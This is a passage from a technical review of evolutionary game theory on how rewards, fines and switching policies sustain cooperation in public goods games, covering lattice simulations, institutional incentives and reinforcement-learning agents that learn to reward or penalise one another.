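At r = 3.8 and γ = 0.1, β must exceed 2.17, but Helbing and colleagues' punishers eliminated defectors in simulations with a fine of 0.33. The gap is large because clustering does not help unaided contributors under weak selection, so they need an r above 5, as in a well-mixed population. The equation is therefore better for comparing strategies than for predicting thresholds on Szolnoki and Perc's lattice.

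The same equation gives conditions for rewarders and combined players, even when fines and rewards have different prices. Let f be the largest fine and c its cost, let h be the largest reward and k its cost, and write T for (20/3)(1 − r/5). A few players with each strategy can spread among defectors if

- punishers: f − (17/3)c > T
- rewarders: h − k > T
- combined players: f − (17/3)c + h − k > T.

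A combined player's fines and rewards add up, as they did at a straight border. With equal prices, r = 2.5 and γ = 0.1, punishers need β above 3.90 and rewarders need β above 3.43, but combined players only need β above 2.00. If a reward is a plain transfer (h = k), rewarding adds nothing, so combined players need the same fine as punishers.

Plain cooperators can't spread among defectors under these conditions, but they can spread among combined players, exactly as fast as punishers do. Combined players grow faster than either rival only when enough of the population defects. With β = 2.5 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is about 13 per cent defectors against plain cooperators and about 22 per cent against punishers. The higher threshold against punishers supports the suggestion that they are the more dangerous rival.

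Without punishers or rewarders, the equation predicts another rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which combined players replace defectors, plain cooperators replace combined players, and defectors replace plain cooperators. Wang and colleagues found a cycle of this kind for pool punishers, who, like combined players, pay the same amount whatever their companions do.

The cycle with combined players would probably not last if the whole population moved through it together. Topaz's test compares the growth rates of rare strategies with their rates of decline. To pass it here, combined players would have to grow faster among defectors than defectors decline among combined players, which they never do. At β = 2.5, γ = 0.1 and r = 2.5, they grow only about 1/24 as fast, so the swings keep growing until a strategy disappears. On a lattice, regions at different stages of the cycle could prevent this,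 as they do in other spatial cycles, but the equation does not represent separate regions.

If punishers are present, the population can also end up as a mix of punishers and plain cooperators. Defectors can't enter this mix while enough of its members punish, and combined players can't enter it because giving rewards would lower their payoffs. So plain cooperators might give the combined strategy another cycle in which it can survive, but they would not protect it from punishers.

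### Rewards only for those who reward

Players who both reward and punish lose to players who only punish, because they give those players rewards. Szolnoki and Perc ended their 2013 paper with a variant that removes this weakness by letting only players who give rewards receive them.

The example used earlier to compare the four strategies also shows how the new rule works. The player is in a group with two defectors, one punisher and one combined player, with r = 2.5, β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1.

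| Player who takes the seat | Every contributor can receive rewards | Only those who reward can receive them |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0.7250 | 0.7250 |
| Plain cooperator | 0.6375 | 0.5000 |
| Punisher | 0.5875 | 0.4500 |
| Rewarder | 0.5875 | 0.6125 |
| Combined strategy | 0.5375 | 0.5625 |

The combined player now earns more than the punisher. In general, its lead is (β − γ) times the share of companions who reward, so it is never behind as long as a reward gives the receiver more than it takes from the giver. The rule also gives rewarders the same lead over plain cooperators, who can therefore no longer get ahead by free riding on rewards.

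Rewarders can still free ride on fines. A rewarder gives and receives the same rewards as a combined player but does not pay to fine defectors. In the same position, it therefore earns more than a combined player by γ times the share of defectors, so a different rival now outperforms the combined strategy.

This explains why Szolnoki and Perc found that players who both reward and punish survive under this rule only where rewarders do. Punishing gave them no additional benefit, and punishers did better than rewarders only when costs were high relative to fines and rewards. The combined strategy could beat rewarders too only if contributors who do not punish lost something, for example by being fined for failing to fine defectors.

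### Defectors who reward each other

Defectors might adopt the same rule and reward only one another. Szolnoki and Perc tested this in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation* (2015) with four strategies: plain cooperators, plain defectors, and a rewarding version of each. In every group, rewarding cooperators each contribute 1 unit to a fund, which the game multiplies and divides among them alone. Rewarding defectors have a separate fund with the same multiplier. A fund's only contributor just gets the unit back.

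Players who pay into a fund never lose by doing so, and they gain when others like them are in the group. Both plain strategies therefore die out if the fund's multiplier is above 1. In a well-mixed population that starts with equal numbers of rewarding cooperators and rewarding defectors, the defectors always win if r is below 5, no matter how large the multiplier is.

On the lattice, rewards help cooperators even when defectors have equal access to them. At r = 3.5, raising only the fund's multiplier can turn a population of rewarding defectors into one of rewarding cooperators. Players must gather in groups of their own kind to collect rewards, which lets cooperators also benefit from one another's contributions but leaves defectors with nobody to exploit.

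At r = 3.8, cooperators formed only small clusters when the funds had no effect. A multiplier of 1.3 made the clusters larger. At 2, the cooperators took over the whole lattice because the border between the two sides stayed almost intact. When Szolnoki and Perc replaced half of the links between neighbours with random ones, the funds still helped cooperators, but less.

Rewarders did better than both defectors and plain cooperators. The results do not show that adding punishment would help, because the game included neither punishers nor combined players. A combined player who received the same rewards as a rewarder would again earn less wherever it had defectors to fine.

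### Defectors who punish

When defectors can fine contributors, the effect on punishers depends on r. Szolnoki and Perc found that at r = 3.8, punishing defectors survived only in a tiny part of the phase diagram, even though their fines had the same strength and cost as the punishers' fines. At r = 3.0, in a game with only punishers and punishing defectors, the punishers could not survive at any values of β and γ.

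Ordinary defectors enabled the punishers to survive. An ordinary defector near a cluster of punishers doesn't give up any of its payoff to fine others, so it earns more than a punishing defector in the same place, and ordinary defectors replace punishing ones there. The punishers then replace the ordinary defectors behind this front. As the cluster grows, a thin layer of ordinary defectors moves outward with it and separates it from the punishing defectors.

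Szolnoki and Perc showed this by placing two clusters of punishers among punishing defectors. The much smaller cluster was surrounded by a layer of ordinary defectors and grew to fill the lattice, while the larger one had no such layer and shrank. Higher costs can therefore help punishers by giving ordinary defectors a larger advantage over punishing defectors. At low costs, all three strategies can instead survive in a cycle.

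The rescue depends on a cluster of punishers surviving among ordinary defectors long enough to start growing. In one run at r = 3.0, punishers barely survived the early stages on a lattice with 640,000 players. Punishers take over a large population at these parameter values, but they would probably die out in a much smaller one, leaving only the two kinds of defector.

Szolnoki and Perc did not include rewarders or combined players in this game. Fines imposed by defectors would fall equally on every contributor in the same position, so combined players would remain at the same disadvantage against punishers. But the fines would make contributing less profitable, as a lower r does, and combined players survived over a larger range of costs at low r. Combined players could conceivably benefit if defectors displaced punishers more than they displaced combined players.

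Some defectors may instead fine other defectors, since they profit when others contribute. Helbing and colleagues tested these punishing defectors alongside plain cooperators and ordinary defectors at r = 3.8. When fining cost less than about 0.095, the punishing defectors and plain cooperators could together drive out ordinary defectors. The punishing defectors exploited the cooperators' contributions and kept ordinary defectors away.

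Larger fines eventually destroyed this alliance, because punishing defectors also fine each other. With γ = 0.01, ordinary defectors returned once β passed 2.167, and punishing defectors died out at 3.878. The population was then the same as if nobody had imposed fines.

These punishing defectors usually die out quickly when contributors who punish are also present. Helbing and colleagues found that the two kinds of punisher help each other survive in a small region of low punishment costs and moderate fines. The punishing defectors help fine ordinary defectors, and they benefit from exploiting the contributing punishers. Players who both reward and punish could receive the same help with fining, but they would still pay to give rewards, while the contributing punishers would receive those rewards without giving any.

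## Using reward and punishment at different times

Players with the combined strategy spend γ in every group because they fine every defector and reward every contributor. They could spend much less by using only one tool at a time, rewarding when contributors are scarce and fining when defectors are scarce, because each tool would then apply to few players.

The table shows how much each type of contributor spends per group in a well-mixed population, as a multiple of γ. The switcher, a new type, rewards while contributors are in the minority and fines once they are in the majority.

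| Share of contributors | Rewarder | Punisher | Combined strategy | Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the population moved at an even pace from no contributors to all contributors, combined players would spend γ on average, punishers and rewarders γ/2, and switchers γ/4. A switcher uses one tool at a time, so it influences a companion as much as a punisher or a rewarder does, and half as much as a combined player does.

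The best time to switch between rewarding and punishing depends on how much each costs. If fining one defector costs c and rewarding one contributor costs k, the total costs are equal when the share of contributors is c/(c + k). This share is one half if a fine and a reward cost the same, and one third if a reward costs twice as much as a fine.

### Rewarders who make way for punishers

In Hilbe and Sigmund's two-player game, a population goes through these two stages without anyone planning it. A donor can give a recipient a gift that costs the donor c and is worth b to the recipient. The recipient can then pay γ to reward a gift or fine a refusal, which raises or lowers the donor's payoff by β.

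Donors come in four types. One type always gives and another never does. The other two are opportunists, who give to partners they know use incentives that make giving worthwhile, and refuse partners they know use none. When they know nothing about a partner, trusting opportunists give and wary ones refuse. Recipients also have four options: do nothing, reward, fine, or both reward and fine. Since every player acts as both donor and recipient, there are 4 × 4 = 16 strategies.

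The outcome depends on μ, the probability that a donor knows how the partner reacts. Suppose that b is 4, c is 1, and β and γ are both 2, and that everyone is a wary opportunist who neither rewards nor fines, so nobody gives anything. A newcomer who rewards receives gifts only from donors who know about the rewards, and pays only when a gift arrives, so it gains 2μ on average as a recipient. A newcomer who fines also receives gifts from informed donors, but must pay to fine the rest. Its average gain is 4μ − 2(1 − μ), which is positive only if μ is above one third. If μ is 0.2, the rewarder gains 0.4 and the punisher loses 0.8.

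Rewarders can therefore spread where punishers can't. Once rewarders are common, trusting donors do better than wary ones, because they earn a reward every time, while wary donors earn one only when informed about their partner. Trusting opportunists then take over, and most players give unless they know that a partner uses no incentives. A rewarder now gets a gift worth 4 and spends 2 on rewarding it, while a punisher gets the same gift and spends nothing because there is nobody to fine. So punishers replace the rewarders, and the population ends up giving by default and fining the rare refusal. For the same reason, punishers would also replace recipients who both reward and punish.

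Rewards matter most when players know little about each other. In Hilbe and Sigmund's calculations for very large populations, punishment alone made cooperation likely only when μ was above about one third. Adding rewards lowered this threshold to one quarter. Below one quarter, the population could instead cycle between reward-driven cooperation and defection. In a population of 100 players with no information about each other, escaping from defection took about 500 random changes of strategy when players could reward, and almost 500,000 when they could only punish.

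This route does not always end in the best outcome for the players. If a reward is worth more than it costs, a population of rewarders earns more than a population of punishers, but punishers still replace the rewarders. Hilbe and Sigmund contrast this with an experiment by Rand and colleagues, in which rewarding worked much better than punishing. People played fifty rounds with the same three partners, and incentives were worth three times their cost. Hilbe and Sigmund's explanation is that people who got no reward from a partner would feel cheated and stop rewarding that partner. Punishers then can't keep collecting rewards without giving any, much as in the lattice game, where only rewarders can receive them.

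Rewards can also help a punishment fund get started. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, studied a very large well-mixed population in which some contributors paid into a reward fund and others into a fund for fines. When only one player in 10,000 paid for fines, these pool punishers could spread only if there was also a reward fund. They then took over, and the rewarders disappeared. This result depends on more favourable assumptions than Hilbe and Sigmund's. Pool punishers received a double share of the rewards, paid a tenth of what rewarders paid, and also fined plain cooperators, which kept second-order free riders out afterwards.

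### A budget that moves from reward to fines

An institution can follow the same sequence on purpose. In *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015), an outside body has a fixed budget for each group in a public goods game and divides it between rewards and fines. The contributors in a group share the reward money equally, and the defectors share the fines. A lone contributor in a group of five can therefore receive the whole group's budget, while five contributors get a fifth each.

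Chen and colleagues asked which division does most to reduce a defector's advantage at a given share of contributors, x. Every unit of money moved from fines to rewards changes that advantage by the same amount, so the best choice is always to spend everything on one tool. With equally effective tools and groups of five, rewards reduce it in proportion to

1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + (1 − x)³ + (1 − x)⁴,

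and fines in proportion to the same sum with x in place of 1 − x. The two sums are equal at x = 0.5. The institution should reward below that point and fine above it, whatever its budget and whatever r is. If a unit spent on fines has 1.5 times the effect of a unit spent on rewards, the switch should come earlier, at about 38 per cent contributors.

The next table applies their formulas to groups of five with r = 2, where reward and punishment are equally effective. Without incentives, a defector's advantage is then 0.6. Each figure is the budget per player above which the result holds.

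| Policy | A few contributors can spread | Full cooperation resists a few defectors | Full cooperation follows from any mixed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fines only | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Rewards, then fines | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Rewards are effective for starting cooperation, and fines for protecting it. Switching from rewards to fines combines these advantages. The switching policy is hardest to sustain when about half the population cooperates, because there is no small group of cooperators to reward or defectors to fine. Even then, it needs only about half the budget that rewards or fines would need alone.

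Switching also costs less in total. Chen and colleagues calculated how much the institution spent under each policy to bring a population with one contributor to full cooperation, and to restore full cooperation after one defector appeared. Switching was the cheapest way to establish cooperation. For restoring it, switching and fines cost about the same, while rewards cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more because the institution had to keep paying everyone who cooperated.

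On a lattice of 10,000 players, the institution chose rewards or fines for each group separately, according to the group's makeup. With r = 2 and a budget of 0.22 per player, rewards alone produced scattered islands of contributors with defectors among them, and never full cooperation. The switching policy began with the same islands, but where contributors reached a local majority, the institution changed to fines, and the islands grew into solid clusters that displaced all the defectors. In a well-mixed population that started with few contributors, the same budget would, by the formulas above, leave their share stuck at about 31 per cent.

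Chen and colleagues updated all players at once in their main simulations. The results were qualitatively the same when they updated one player at a time, used smaller populations or larger neighbourhoods, or let the institution make errors. Shifting money gradually from rewards to fines worked less well than switching suddenly, and an institution that knew only the population average did worse than one that knew each neighbourhood.

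### When one tool is cheapest

Wang, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games*, looked for the cheapest policy for institutions that must keep the balance between reward and punishment fixed. Players meet in pairs in a prisoner's dilemma. Only the sum of the reward and the fine affects how fast cooperation spreads, and it must exceed the cost of cooperating for cooperation to spread at all. The policy is cheapest when the sum is exactly twice that cost, since smaller incentives work too slowly and larger ones are too expensive.

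The best balance depends on where the population starts and where the institution wants it to end:

- To raise cooperation from 1 to 50 per cent, rewards alone are cheapest.
- To raise it from 50 to 99 per cent, fines alone are cheapest, and rewards alone would cost about 18 times as much.
- To raise it from 1 to 99 per cent, an equal mix is cheapest, at 36 per cent less than either tool alone.

Together, the first two cases amount to rewarding first and punishing later. An institution that covered the whole distance this way, switching at 50 per cent, would pay about a sixth of what the equal mix costs. This figure uses Wang and colleagues' cost measure, which squares the spending at each moment and so gives heavy spending disproportionate weight. If spending is simply added up, with incentives of the same size, switching would cost about 30 per cent as much as the equal mix. A fixed mix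 is therefore a compromise for an institution that must use one policy for both stages.

Costs are harder to calculate in finite populations because chance can undo the cooperation an institution has paid for. In *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2022) proved that a mix of reward and punishment can still be cheaper for the same long-run level of cooperation. In *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024), the institution saves money more simply, by rewarding only while cooperators are below a set number and punishing only while defectors are too common. This punishment rule is nearly the opposite of Chen and colleagues' policy, which reserves fines for when defectors are few.

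When players misjudge each other's payoffs, a smaller incentive can be enough to maintain cooperation. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) model this in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*, where players misjudge payoffs by a fixed percentage. Suppose cooperating costs 1 and is worth 2 to the partner, the institution divides its incentives equally, cooperators see only half of a defector's payoff, and defectors see 90 per cent of a cooperator's. An incentive of 0.65 then protects full cooperation, compared with 1 when everyone sees correctly, but starting cooperation among defectors takes 1.12. The error makes defectors' payoffs look closer to zero. This helps cooperation when it is common, because defectors are then doing well, but hinders it when it is rare, because fines then push defectors' payoffs below zero.

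In Fang and colleagues' lattice game, third parties punish groups where cooperation is weak and reward groups where it is strong, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' order. This combination succeeded where either tool alone failed, probably because treating whole groups differently gives neighbourhoods full of contributors a larger lead over neighbourhoods full of defectors. *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) also found, in an experiment with 280 students, that third parties who could both reward and punish greatly raised cooperation. Combining the two tools can therefore work without switching from one to the other over time, as long as someone outside the game supplies them.

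### Institutions don't have to compete

An institution never has to earn as much as the people it pays or fines. Nguyen and colleagues note that theirs takes no part in the game and faces no selection, so it can't be outcompeted. A player who both rewards and punishes bears the cost of doing so, and loses followers whenever someone nearby avoids that cost. The success of an institution's combined policy therefore doesn't show that a player's combined strategy would survive.

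Chen and colleagues also tested a version in which every player pays an equal charge to fund the institution. The results were the same, because the charge cancels out when players compare payoffs and nobody can gain an advantage by avoiding it. With peer incentives, a player can stop paying by copying a neighbour who doesn't pay.

Players can spend more where defection is spreading. In *Evolutionary advantages of adaptive rewarding* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012), rewarders on a lattice begin by giving nothing. Whenever a player switches to defection, the rewarders in that player's groups raise their rewards by one step. All rewarders lower their rewards by one step every second round, so rewards lapse where defection isn't spreading.

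This timing deals with the plain cooperators who undermine steady rewarders. At r = 2, with rewards costing a tenth of their value, steady rewarding left defectors in the population at almost every strength of reward, because the three strategies formed a cycle. Adaptive rewarders removed the defectors with much smaller reward steps, and plain cooperators never became established. Part of the improvement may come from larger rewards, since an adaptive rewarder can go up several steps while a steady one always stays at the first. But adaptive rewarders also stop rewarding when the danger has passed, which leaves plain cooperators no rewards to collect.

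Plain cooperators survived under other conditions. At r = 4.4, when the cost of rewarding was high, a mixture of plain cooperators and defectors displaced the rewarders altogether. At r = 3.5, plain cooperators lasted only in small patches where rewarders and defectors met.

Adaptive punishers did even better, needing a much smaller step to eliminate defectors at the same relative cost. Rewarders advanced faster into the defectors' territory but left a ragged border where defectors could survive. Punishers advanced slowly and kept their clusters compact. Neither version of the game included players who could both reward and punish.

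### Would a switching player survive?

The argument that ruled out the combined strategy does not apply to a player who switches between reward and punishment. This player spends the smaller of a punisher's γd and a rewarder's γ(1 − d), where d is the share of defectors among its companions. So it never earns less than a punisher, a rewarder or a combined player would in the same position, and it sometimes earns more.

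However, switching between reward and punishment would not prevent rewarding from dying out. Where contributors are in the majority, a switcher accepts rewards but gives none, so it exploits combined players just as a punisher does. Once defectors are gone, switchers and punishers behave identically, and which of them prevails is random.

Plain cooperators are still a problem for switchers because they spend nothing on rewards or punishment. A switcher spends at most γ/2 per group, half of what a combined player spends. It earns as much as a plain cooperator would in its place only when the other group members are all defectors or all contributors.

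Switching may also add a cost, because a player has to find out how many defectors there are. If this costs τ per group, a switcher earns more than a punisher only when γ(2d − 1) is greater than τ. With γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.02, more than 60 per cent of the switcher's companions would have to be defectors. At full cooperation, the switcher would still pay τ while the punisher paid nothing.

*Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games* (2018) includes such a monitoring cost. Its switching players fine defectors when there are few in the group and exclude them from the shared pot when there are many. If the group already has a switcher, a plain cooperator gets the same benefit as another switcher would, without the cost of monitoring and enforcement. A lone switcher can still profit from excluding defectors, because its own share of the pot grows. Rewarding someone else doesn't increase the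 giver's share in this way, so the success of a switch to exclusion would be weak evidence that a switch involving rewards can succeed.

Players could benefit from a reputation for rewarding. In Hilbe and Sigmund's game, rewarders can invade because rewarding attracts gifts from informed partners. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* extends that idea to groups, where each player may hope that someone else will do the rewarding. A switcher might gain from being known as a rewarder early on and as a punisher later, but partners would have to know whether it would reward or punish next.

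On Szolnoki and Perc's lattice, how well switchers do depends largely on how much of their surroundings they can observe. If they judge each group separately, they don't fine anyone in a group where all four companions are defectors, and they have nobody there to reward. At a straight border between switchers and defectors, the defector at the border then receives four fines instead of the seven that punishers would impose. With r = 2.5, β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1, a switcher's lead over that defector is about 0.98, compared with 1.29 for a punisher, so the punisher should win an indirect competition for territory. At a straight border, switchers would do better than punishers only if an incentive cost its giver more than three quarters of its value.

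Switchers who judged by all 20 of their companion places would see 35 per cent defectors at this border and act exactly like punishers. They would reward only in small or exposed clusters. Rewarding there could help cooperation get started, but a simulation would be needed to find out whether it helps enough to matter.

Chen and colleagues report that participants in experiments tend to reward at first and switch to punishment as contributions fall. Their own policy also switches from reward to punishment, but it does so as contributions rise, so the reasons for switching appear to differ. They leave open whether punishing when defection is widespread is a mistake or a sensible response to something their model omits.

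## Agents that learn to reward and penalise by reinforcement learning

In the models so far, a player usually changes its behaviour by copying someone who earns more. With reinforcement learning, an artificial agent can instead learn from its own results. It tries an action and becomes more or less likely to repeat it, depending on the payoff. The agent compares what different actions earn it in the same position, among the same companions, whereas a player who copies compares its total with that of a neighbour who has different companions.

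This removes the combined strategy's main protection on a lattice. At a straight border with punishers, a combined player (B) can earn more than the punisher (P) opposite because more of its companions reward it. But those companions reward every contributor, so the combined player would receive the same rewards if it stopped rewarding others. An agent can learn this by trial and error and save 5γ across its five groups.

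### From trial and error to the replicator equation

Cross-learning is one of the simplest learning rules. An agent keeps a probability for each action. After an action returns a payoff u between 0 and 1, the agent raises that action's probability from π to π + αu(1 − π), where α is a small step size, and scales down the other probabilities so that they all still sum to 1.

Suppose an agent uses two actions equally often and α is 0.1. The first action pays 0.8 and the second 0.7. Using the first raises its probability to 0.54, and using the second lowers the first's probability to 0.465. On average, the first action's probability rises by 0.0025. In general, the average change is

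α × π × (the action's payoff − the agent's average payoff).

This is the replicator equation, with the probability of an action in place of a strategy's share of the population. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that, as the step size shrinks, cross-learning follows the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates their theorem.

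Each learner has its own replicator equation. In a well-mixed population playing the four-strategy game, combined players die out because punishers and rewarders in the same position spend less than they do. With learning, the same comparison applies within each agent, wherever it is on the lattice, so every agent gradually gives up the combined strategy. This happens for all values of r and β, even those at which copying would have let combined players survive.

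Suppose the agent can also contribute without rewarding or punishing (C). Choosing C over B immediately saves γ in every group. Fines and rewards might persuade others to contribute, but only in later rounds. That benefit then raises the payoffs of all the agent's actions equally, so it does not favour B. If B earns 0.1 less than C on the scale from 0 to 1 and α is 0.01, an agent that starts by using both equally often will use B about 5 per cent of the time after 3,000 rounds.

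*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derived the same pressure to leave punishment to others for agents that follow the gradient, the direction in which their expected payoff rises fastest. In its public goods game, the gradient for punishing minus the gradient for only contributing is −k times the expected number of defectors among the other players, where k is the cost of imposing one fine. This difference is never positive. With ten players, k = 0.35 and each of the others defecting a third of the time, it is −1.05. Cooperation collapsed from every starting point. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) points to the risk of retaliation as a further reason to leave punishment to others.

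### Other learning rules

Many modern systems use policy-gradient methods, which store a numerical preference for each action and convert the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent changes each preference by the action's advantage over the average, multiplied by the action's probability. Multiplying by the probability slows learning about rare actions, so the result only resembles the replicator equation.

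This can help the combined strategy for a while. Suppose an agent defects 20 per cent of the time for a payoff of 1, punishes (P) 10 per cent of the time for 1.5, and uses the combined strategy (B) 70 per cent of the time for 1.4. At first, its preference for B rises almost three times as fast as its preference for P, even though P earns more. Once defection has faded, leaving only P and B, B loses ground. A corrected version, the natural gradient, removes the extra factor and recovers the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) extends this correction to neural networks.

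A Q-learning agent instead keeps a running estimate of what each action will earn, including expected later rewards, and usually picks an action with a high estimate. If it chooses by softmax at a fixed "temperature", which sets how random its choices are, a version that updates all estimates together follows the replicator equation plus a term that acts like mutation. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) describes the result as a compromise between earning more and staying random. An action that earns less then never quite disappears, but only because the agent keeps experimenting. If B earns 0.1 less than C and the temperature is 0.05, the agent ends up using B about 14 per cent as often as C.

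### Paying others through their next learning step

An agent could learn to keep giving incentives if its learning accounted for their later effect on others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) built such an agent in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. They argued that just adding a "give reward" action works poorly, because an ordinary learner judges an action by the rewards in the same episode (one complete run of the game), but recipients usually change their behaviour only over many episodes.

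Each of their agents, i, has an incentive function with parameters η_i, which sets what it pays the others after seeing what they did. Every recipient j adds these payments to its game rewards and updates its own policy parameters θ_j:

θ̂_j = θ_j + α Σ_t ∇log π_j(a_t) G_j(t).

Here π_j(a_t) is the probability of the action that j took at step t, and G_j(t) is everything j received from then on, including payments. The update makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it. The agents then play another episode with their new policies, and each payer i adjusts η_i to increase

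J_i(θ̂) − κ × (total payments by i),

where J_i is i's own game reward in the new episode and κ is the weight on the cost of paying. The effect of the payments on J_i is

∂J_i/∂η_i = Σ_{j≠i} (∂θ̂_j/∂η_i)ᵀ ∂J_i/∂θ̂_j.

The first factor measures how a change in i's incentives would have altered j's learning step. The second measures how the resulting change in j's policy affects i's game reward.

These agents can't impose penalties. Their payments range from zero to a maximum of 2 or 3, so each agent can become a rewarder but not a punisher or a combined player.

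An agent that looks only one step ahead gives its payments very little credit for changing a companion's behaviour. In a public goods game with r = 2.5, each contribution by a companion is worth 0.5 to the payer. Suppose the companion contributes a third of the time and learns by softmax gradient with α = 0.1. Promising it 0.1 more per contribution costs the payer about 0.033 per game, but the resulting change in behaviour earns the payer only about 0.0005 in the next game. The payer would have to count the benefit over roughly 67 games, or set κ far below 1, for the promise to seem worthwhile. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the cost can drive payments to zero before their effect is measurable.

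Their agents nevertheless learned to reward cooperation. In one game, a player must give up 1 unit of reward to pull a lever so that the other can collect 10 at a door. Pairs of these agents came close to the best joint reward of 9, while ordinary learners found no cooperative solution. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, one agent cleaned while the other harvested apples and rewarded the cleaner. Once the cleaner had become reliable, the harvester also began rewarding attempts that missed the waste, probably because it no longer saw enough misses to distinguish them from successes.

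An agent can also learn to use rewards to exploit others. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, the incentive-giving agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself.

Allowing negative payments would change the equations only slightly, but it probably wouldn't produce an agent that rewards and punishes at the same time. When a companion can only contribute or defect, its learning depends on the sum of the reward for contributing and the fine for defecting. If rewards and fines cost the same to give, rewards are again cheaper while contributing is rare, and fines are cheaper once it is common. An agent that learned to keep its costs down would therefore switch from rewards to fines as cooperation spread. It would use both at once only if neither was strong enough alone.

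### Gifts and learned penalties

A simpler way to influence others is gifting, in which an agent gives away part of its own reward. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) found that gifting made selfish learners more likely to reach the best joint outcome in risky coordination games.

Garrido-Merchán illustrates the underlying problem with two hunters. They get 4 each if both hunt a stag, but one who hunts a stag alone gets only 1. A hunter who goes after hares always gets 3. Learners who make occasional mistakes spend almost all their time hunting hares, because this is safer if a partner errs. Gifts are needed only until both hunt stags, because neither then gains by switching. In a public goods game with r below 5, a contributor always gains by stopping, so gifts would have to continue.

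Penalties are hard to learn for the same reason as rewards. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving ordinary independent learners a punishment action often fails to produce cooperation. Some earlier methods added an artificial bonus for punishing. In the Coin Game, where agents do best by leaving coins of their partner's colour alone, one of these methods taught both agents to punish everything, and they collected the bonuses without ever learning to pick up coins. Another method, which trained a separate punishment network to increase the group's total reward, also failed in that game.

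Tang and colleagues' agents learn which of the other agents' actions harm them, but they do not learn from their payoffs whether to punish those actions. A formula sets how often and how severely they punish, and makes punishment less likely when past fines haven't reduced defection.

In a public goods game with five players, Tang and colleagues calculated that contributing gives a higher payoff than not contributing if r/5 − 1 + 4δ is positive, where δ is the fine from each of the other players. Since 4δ corresponds to β in the four-strategy game, this is the condition β > 1 − r/5 under which a population of punishers is stable. At r = 3, δ must exceed 0.1. In simulations, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every cost of fining they tried, while a fine of 0.2 did so only at costs up to 0.4. The formula doesn't include this cost because it assumes that agents spend the same on fines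 whether they contribute or not.

Dong and colleagues let learning agents both reward and penalise each other, so an agent could learn the combined strategy. After seeing what the others do, each agent chooses a positive, negative or zero incentive for each of them, and its own payoff falls in proportion to the incentive's size. To prevent agents from leaving others to provide the incentives, the training method encourages agents that behave alike in the game to give similar incentives.

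They first tested this idea, which they call homophily, in their simpler game with punishers and plain cooperators. The smaller of these two groups converted to the other with a probability of 0.2. Populations that began with enough punishers then stayed cooperative. Fining contributors who failed to punish had a similar effect, but only one of three example runs reached stable cooperation. With homophily, learners also achieved stable cooperation in the more complex games. But homophily makes contributors more alike, which suppresses the competition between different ways of giving incentives.

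### Learning agents on a lattice

Several researchers have put learners into the lattice public goods game, where each agent plays in five groups. Contributing to all five costs an agent 5 and returns r, so the agent gains by contributing only if r is above 5, whatever its neighbours do. When agents copy their neighbours' strategies instead of learning, contributors survive if r is above 3.74, because clustering gives them more contributing neighbours than defectors have. Clustering shouldn't help learners in this way, because each learner compares its possible actions in the same position.

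In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained 40,000 agents with a policy-gradient method in which a central network takes the whole lattice as input and helps evaluate each agent's actions. Every run ended in full defection when r was below 5.0 and in full cooperation when it was above. The central network improved each agent's estimates of its own payoff, but gave it no credit for what its contribution brought to others.

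They then added a bonus of 0.75 for each contributor in the group centred on the agent, including the agent itself. An agent thus gains 0.75 directly by contributing, which should lower the threshold to about 4.25. In the simulations, the threshold fell to 4.4.

In *LMFPPO-UBP*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used agents that observe their neighbours' average behaviour, and again found a threshold near 5.0. Training that encouraged more experimentation lowered it to 4.5 or 4.6. They also fined each defector 0.5 per contributing neighbour, at no cost to anyone else. With n contributing neighbours, contributing should then earn more than defecting when r is above 5 − 0.5n. The threshold is 3 when all four neighbours contribute but still 5 when none does, so the fine is better at sustaining cooperation than at starting it. They report that the fine produced stable cooperation at low values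 of r.

| How players change strategy | Incentive | r needed by contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Copying neighbours (Szolnoki and Perc) | None | 3.74 to survive, 5.49 to replace defectors |
| Learning (Yang and colleagues, *MAPPO-LCR*) | None | 5.0 |
| The same | Bonus set by the designers | 4.4 |
| Learning (Yang and colleagues, *LMFPPO-UBP*) | None | About 5.0, or 4.5–4.6 with more experimentation |
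| The same | Fine set by the designers | 3 to 5, by the calculation above |

In *PPO-ACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents trained first at a high r and then at a low one, so they were already inclined to contribute when the game became harder. The paper presents its results as support for the idea that punishment promotes cooperation, but its agents could only contribute or defect, and nobody imposed fines.

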